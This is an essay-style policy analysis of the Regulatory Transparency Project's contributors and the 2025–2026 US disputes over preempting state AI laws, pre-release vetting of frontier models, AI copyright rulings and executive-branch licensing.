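In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The clause exempted laws that apply generally and laws that remove obstacles to AI. A state could still have sued a chatbot company for fraud under a law that covers every seller, but Colorado could not have enforced its AI law, SB24-205.

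RTP released an episode on the clause, *Tech Roundup Episode 27*, on 28 May, within a week of the House vote. Thierer and Frazier discussed with Scott Babwah Brennen, director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, whether it was time for a moratorium. Thierer and Frazier have argued elsewhere for national rules.

Thierer's argument is mostly economic. He and Chilson counted 80 AI measures that states had passed by October 2024 and 762 more that were pending, and warned that start-ups could not keep up with them. In later testimony to Congress, Thierer warned that states were importing "European-style" regulation. Another, practical reason to prefer one rule for the most powerful models is that a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about training also affects Texans, who cannot vote in California.

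Frazier, now also a senior fellow at Chilson's Abundance Institute, told the House Judiciary Committee that the framers replaced the Articles of Confederation partly because states were interfering in national affairs. He argued that if each state may decide how far its own power over AI extends, fifty states will keep testing the limits, and that federal inaction should not count as an invitation to do so. This is a reasonable warning about conflict between states, but it is weaker as a constitutional argument because states have a general power to protect their residents and do not normally need an invitation from Congress to use it.

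The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden on companies. California's 18 AI laws of 2024 included protections for people's digital likenesses and guidance on AI in schools, according to CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance*. Neither has much to do with how a company trains a frontier model. *Patchwork or Consensus*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that supports stronger protections for children, examined state AI laws and did not find the "dire" patchwork that the Trump administration describes. This disagreement suggests that the right was divided over preemption.

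The main argument for state experimentation is that nobody knows yet which rules will work. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argues that America has always divided authority over important new technologies by trial and error. States act first, and Congress then preempts fairly narrow categories of state laws that have caused trouble. A ten-year ban would have stopped that process near the beginning, and the House clause included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

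The two sides are partly talking about different laws. The case for a single rule is strongest for training and testing frontier models, and weakest for local uses such as a Colorado landlord's screening software. Thierer himself made a similar distinction in 2024, when he told Congress that it could not preempt all state activity on AI, and that preemption would be easier for driverless cars and drones than for insurance, policing or education. The proposed moratorium covered far more than driverless cars and drones.

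On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. In *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast on which Thierer was a guest, Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) discussed the procedural hurdles, confusing wording and political manoeuvring behind the defeat. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Supporters had negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic, and when she withdrew from the deal, nearly all of them gave up and voted for removal.

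### From the Action Plan to the December order

Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, the subject of RTP's August 2025 panel. According to the Federalist Society's *America's AI Action Plan*, the plan promised more than 90 federal actions, and the panel was to ask whether its "innovation-first" framing hid deeper constitutional and economic questions. Under one recommendation, which revived part of the moratorium, federal AI money should not go to states with burdensome AI rules, but the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws.

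California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, in September 2025, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025). The law requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It leaves out the shutdown capability, pre-launch testing and outside audits that SB 1047 would have required, according to *Legislative Developments Spotlight on California's SB 53*, a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

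SB 53 is close to what Ball had liked in the earlier bill. After the 2024 veto, he said on a Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry". SB 53 is also much easier to defend against the objections Chilson and Thierer raised in 2024, because a company can start training without first preparing a safety case. Its main weakness is that a developer can publish a poor plan and comply with the law by following it.

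In November 2025 congressional Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025). That failed too, and in December Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and encouraged agencies to consider withholding federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* recounts that the department announced an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026.

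An executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. A company covered by SB 53 must keep obeying it unless a court blocks it, Congress preempts it or California changes it. The task force needs a legal theory that judges will accept. It could argue that existing federal regulations displace a state law. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on a draft of the order, doubted that this argument would work against many of the state laws the order targets, because there are few federal AI regulations. The institute also said that companies harmed by a legally vulnerable law could already sue without the government's help.

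The task force could also rely on the *dormant Commerce Clause*, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against trade from other states or burden it excessively. According to the Harvard essay, the order is at odds with the way that doctrine has developed. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. The power to withhold money is also limited, since an agency can add conditions to a grant only where Congress has allowed it. The order could still have an effect without a court victory, because a state might soften a law to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of funds.

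Thierer's 2024 complaint about making AI policy "by executive fiat" is also relevant to Trump's order, though Biden's order imposed duties on companies and Trump's is aimed at states. RTP's list of emerging technology work ends before SB 53 became law and before Trump signed his order.

### Congress in 2026

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Several combined a national standard with the kind of federal control that Chilson and Thierer had opposed.

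Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the first large attempt on 4 June, when they released a House draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The freeze was shorter and narrower than the 2025 moratorium. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Thierer had praised Obernolte in 2024 for wanting to regulate what AI systems do rather than how companies build them, but the draft would have made audits of the companies mandatory.

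Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws, but it would also have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

By early December, federal proposals had largely dropped the promise to override state laws. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): a revised bill from Trahan called the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would establish AI licensing by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None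 of the three has passed. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

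## Where does the project sit among conservative and libertarian voices on AI?

Most of RTP's AI contributors come from the free-market side of the American right, which wants few new rules for AI and would rather have them from Congress than from fifty states. RTP brings these contributors together for a paper or an hour's discussion, whereas a think tank such as the Cato Institute pays scholars to develop a position over years and publishes the results under its own name. What the contributors publish through their own employers is usually the best evidence of their views. By 2026 they disagreed about a good deal, especially how far the government should be involved before a powerful model is released to the public.

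### Where the contributors work

The table lists the posts of seven people who have spoken on AI for RTP or the wider Society. Most of the details come from their Federalist Society biographies. Dean Ball has since moved to OpenAI (Foundation for American Innovation, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, 2026). He remains a non-resident fellow of the foundation, a think tank usually called FAI.

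| Contributor | Main post | Part in the AI programme | Government service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Thierer | R Street Institute | Co-wrote RTP's 2022 paper | None listed |
| Neil Chilson | Abundance Institute | Co-wrote RTP's 2022 paper | Chief technologist, FTC |
| Kevin Frazier | University of Texas, with posts at Abundance and Cato | RTP podcasts and a panel | None listed |
| Jennifer Huddleston | Cato Institute | Podcast on age verification | None listed |
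| Mario Loyola | Heritage Foundation | RTP panel on the AI Action Plan | White House environmental council |
| Dean Ball | OpenAI, formerly FAI | RTP podcast on state AI laws | White House science office |
| Satya Thallam | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Society panel without an RTP label | White House budget office |

A count of institutions overstates the number of independent opinions, because Frazier has three affiliations and Thierer worked at both Cato and Heritage earlier in his career. Heritage's place in the table is also weak evidence of its view of AI, because Loyola has specialised in environmental permitting, energy and federalism, and a seat on one panel does not amount to a Heritage policy.

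### What should a national rule contain?

Thierer wants Congress to do for AI what it did for the early internet. He contrasts an American "try-first" approach with a European "regulate-first" one and cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as one precedent. That law stopped states from taxing internet access but left most of their other powers alone, so it is a better precedent for narrow preemption than for the broad moratorium of 2025.

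The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that favours light regulation, has proposed a narrower approach in which Congress would override state laws on how companies design, train and validate models, but states would keep enforcing general laws, such as those on consumer protection. ICLE cites a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, which in effect applies nationwide because companies don't train a separate model for each state.

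That is more persuasive than the cost figure ICLE uses, a 2022 estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years. The estimate was about privacy, not AI, and assumed all fifty states would pass their own laws. ICLE's dividing line would also be hard to apply to Colorado's AI law, which puts duties on both developers and users.

Other free-market groups agree that preemption is needed. When the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws, the Free State Foundation's *White House to Congress* (2026) called the request "exactly what the moment calls for". Writing for Cato about a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, Londoño (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws.

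Ball also wants a national rule, but he would base it on state laws. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and Ball proposed making this a federal requirement in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He accused some officials and their allies of "singing a lullaby" about AI's dangers and treating state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophe. Thierer and Ball could both support a bill described as "one national standard" but disagree about its text.

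### Distrust of large technology companies

Many Republicans distrust technology companies at least as much as they distrust regulators. A 2022 Republican bill, the Political BIAS Emails Act, would have stopped email services from using algorithms to send campaign messages to the spam folder unless the user chose to filter them. In their RTP paper that year, Chilson and Thierer criticised both conservative and progressive bills on social media.

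Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a prominent conservative Republican, went much further. In 2023, within months of Chilson and Thierer's post against AI licensing, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a new AI agency, licences and greater liability for developers. Mangu-Ward (2024) recounts the proposal in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason. Hawley has since sponsored the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

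RTP has hosted some people who worry about technology's effect on children. Its podcast on age verification featured Huddleston alongside Clare Morell of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank. Morell has written a guide for parents on keeping children off smartphones.

Mangu-Ward replied to Hawley's side that even the best-informed technologists cannot agree on what AI will do, so politicians are unlikely to predict it any better. This is a good reason to expect a regulator to make mistakes, but it doesn't show that releasing AI early would be the safer mistake.

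ICLE's more developed version of the argument relies on the economic concept of option value. A government that waits can write a better rule once it has seen which harms occur. But waiting works only if the early harms are small enough to repair. If they are irreversible, the same reasoning can favour delaying the product, since testing it first also produces information.

ICLE cites as precedent a 2004 law on private spaceflight, under which Congress held back safety rules for passengers while companies gained experience. But the Federal Aviation Administration still licensed launches to protect the public, and passengers had to consent in writing. AI can harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as patients whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack.

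### Copyright

Copyright divides free-market thinkers who otherwise agree about regulation, because they value both property and the freedom to build things without asking. Developers train language models on copies of enormous numbers of texts, many of them copyrighted. American law generally requires the owner's consent for copying unless the copying is *fair use*. To decide whether it is, judges weigh the purpose of the use (especially whether it produces something new), the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

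RTP discussed AI training and copyright in November 2023 in its podcast Tech Roundup 22. Brent Skorup moderated a discussion among Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI; Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley; and Kristian Stout of ICLE.

A defender of property rights can argue that a novelist owns her book just as a farmer owns his timber, and that an AI company should pay for what it uses. The argument for letting companies train without permission is that copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts and ideas in it, which anyone may learn from. If every copy needed permission, perhaps only the richest companies could afford to train a model. The principle of permissionless innovation does not settle the dispute, because the permission would come from a copyright owner, not a government official.

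The courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use either. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Also in June, another judge ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had not shown enough harm to their market, but he wrote that such copying would often be illegal.

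In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. According to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. The large cases by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

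Under these rulings, copyright owners have the best chance of winning when a developer used pirated copies or built a direct competitor. An author also has to find out whether a company used her book, and California's law on training data could help. ICLE's proposed preemption appears to cover that law, so a conservative who wants both strong copyright and a single national rule may have to choose between them, unless Congress writes its own disclosure requirement.

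### The 2026 argument over vetting

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public for now, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation but now began to consider checking models before release.

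In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) suggested that companies voluntarily give new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious danger, it would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA could then use an existing emergency fund to help, for example, a county election office find and fix its weak points before attackers could use the model.

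They doubted that the president could make any of this compulsory. They read the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power, which Biden had used, as a way to find weak points in supply chains, not to demand a company's model. ARI, Thallam's organisation, reads the Act more broadly. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026), ARI asked the administration to use the Act to require reports on risks such as cyberattacks. It also asked that federal contracts depend on an evaluation before release and a "greenlight".

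The Ball and Frazier plan has its own legal weakness. Before the fund can be used, CISA's director must find that a "specific significant incident" is likely to occur imminently. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a dangerous model would probably qualify, but a release raises the general risk of attacks without showing that any particular attack is likely. The plan also depends on companies volunteering, which they might do to avoid blame for an attack or to prevent a mandatory system.

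Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, made his comparison with drug approval the day after they published, as Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted the same day that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) took this as a sign that drug-style approval was unlikely. The conservative news site also quoted Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who said the government's job was "maintaining safety".

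In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another free-market think tank, opposed any mandatory scheme. He argued that companies have good commercial reasons to police themselves, and that lawsuits would strengthen those reasons. Anthropic had found the problem with Mythos and held the model back without being ordered to. But one company's caution is weak evidence of how its competitors will act.

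Lyons also thought a certificate would give a false sense of security, because developers cannot eliminate even ordinary errors from their models. That is a sound objection to certifying a model as safe in general, but it applies less to testing whether a model can break into a network, which is what the British institute measured.

Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled that day, saying it "could have been a blocker". *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had each spoken to Trump in the hours before. The leaked draft would have given the government access to models for 90 days before launch, on a voluntary basis.

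Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), cut this to at most 30 days. That period comes before a company shares the model with other trusted partners, so the wait before a public release could be longer. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Ball and Frazier had wanted CAISI, a civilian office, to rely on publicly disclosed tests.

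The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but this didn't limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone.

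In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for Cato, Frazier (2026) said that the public had learned of the decision from Anthropic, that no company could have planned for it, and that its legal basis was doubtful. He also thought the government should treat similar models from other companies the same way. Two weeks later, after OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Ball concluded that the supposedly voluntary programme had become licensing in practice, with no published requirements for a licence.

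By mid-July Fable was available again, with tighter safeguards. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thought it might be worse than formal licensing, because the FDA at least works under a statute, gives reasons and allows appeals. Londoño still opposed drug-style approval for AI, but he wanted Congress to pass a law that would limit officials as well as companies. His position differs from Chilson and Thierer's older view that existing law was mostly enough.

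Ball himself proposed that government-approved private auditors check whether companies follow their safety plans, including when they use AI to build better AI. A certified company might gain some protection from lawsuits or easier access to federal contracts. He preferred private bodies because they can pay more than the government and adapt faster. He acknowledged that auditors would at first hold a company only to promises it had written itself. Ball had a stake in the question, since he was about to join OpenAI and was affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes private auditing.

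Private regulation also has critics among RTP's contributors. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, urged caution about an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. He would reserve new governance for clear market failures, or for cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development. Courts have become warier of private regulators. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a member before a government agency had reviewed the decision. Ball's auditors would face less legal risk if certification stayed optional.

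Cato's autumn articles continued to argue for limits on both sides. On 13 October, Londoño's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomed a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as "in many ways a positive step", though it left questions open. A week later, his *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies had few clear limits and put protected speech at risk.

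In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Londoño's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (2026) argued that the threat of a presidential veto could push lawmakers towards light federal rules. Huddleston's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (2026) added that policies blocking competitive open models would harm American industry. The October warning and the November hope are compatible if Congress writes a narrow law with published standards and a right of appeal. But such a law could also give officials a stronger legal basis for blocking a model than they had in June.

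### How much influence has RTP had?

Several contributors have worked in government, but that is weak evidence of RTP's influence. Chilson had left the FTC before he wrote the 2022 paper, and Loyola's White House work was on environmental reviews. Ball is the most plausible link between RTP and federal AI policy. He appeared on RTP's podcast in March 2025 and then joined the White House science office, where he had "a key role" in drafting the AI Action Plan, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025). But he was already an established writer on AI policy before the podcast, so there is little reason to think the plan's ideas came from that conversation.

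Similar ideas are also weak evidence that officials drew on the project's work. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, described part of the White House's legislative framework as "essentially the blueprint" its side had promoted for years. In that part, the White House opposed a new federal AI rulemaking body and favoured oversight by existing agencies, as Chilson and Thierer do. R Street and ICLE have made much the same case, and Chilson and Thierer have repeated theirs through other organisations, so the resemblance is not enough to identify which publication officials read.

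No official is known to have cited an RTP paper, and no drafter is known to have recalled using one. Either would be much stronger evidence of influence. The cancelled signing in May 2026 can be traced more clearly, to telephone calls from technology executives and a former adviser.
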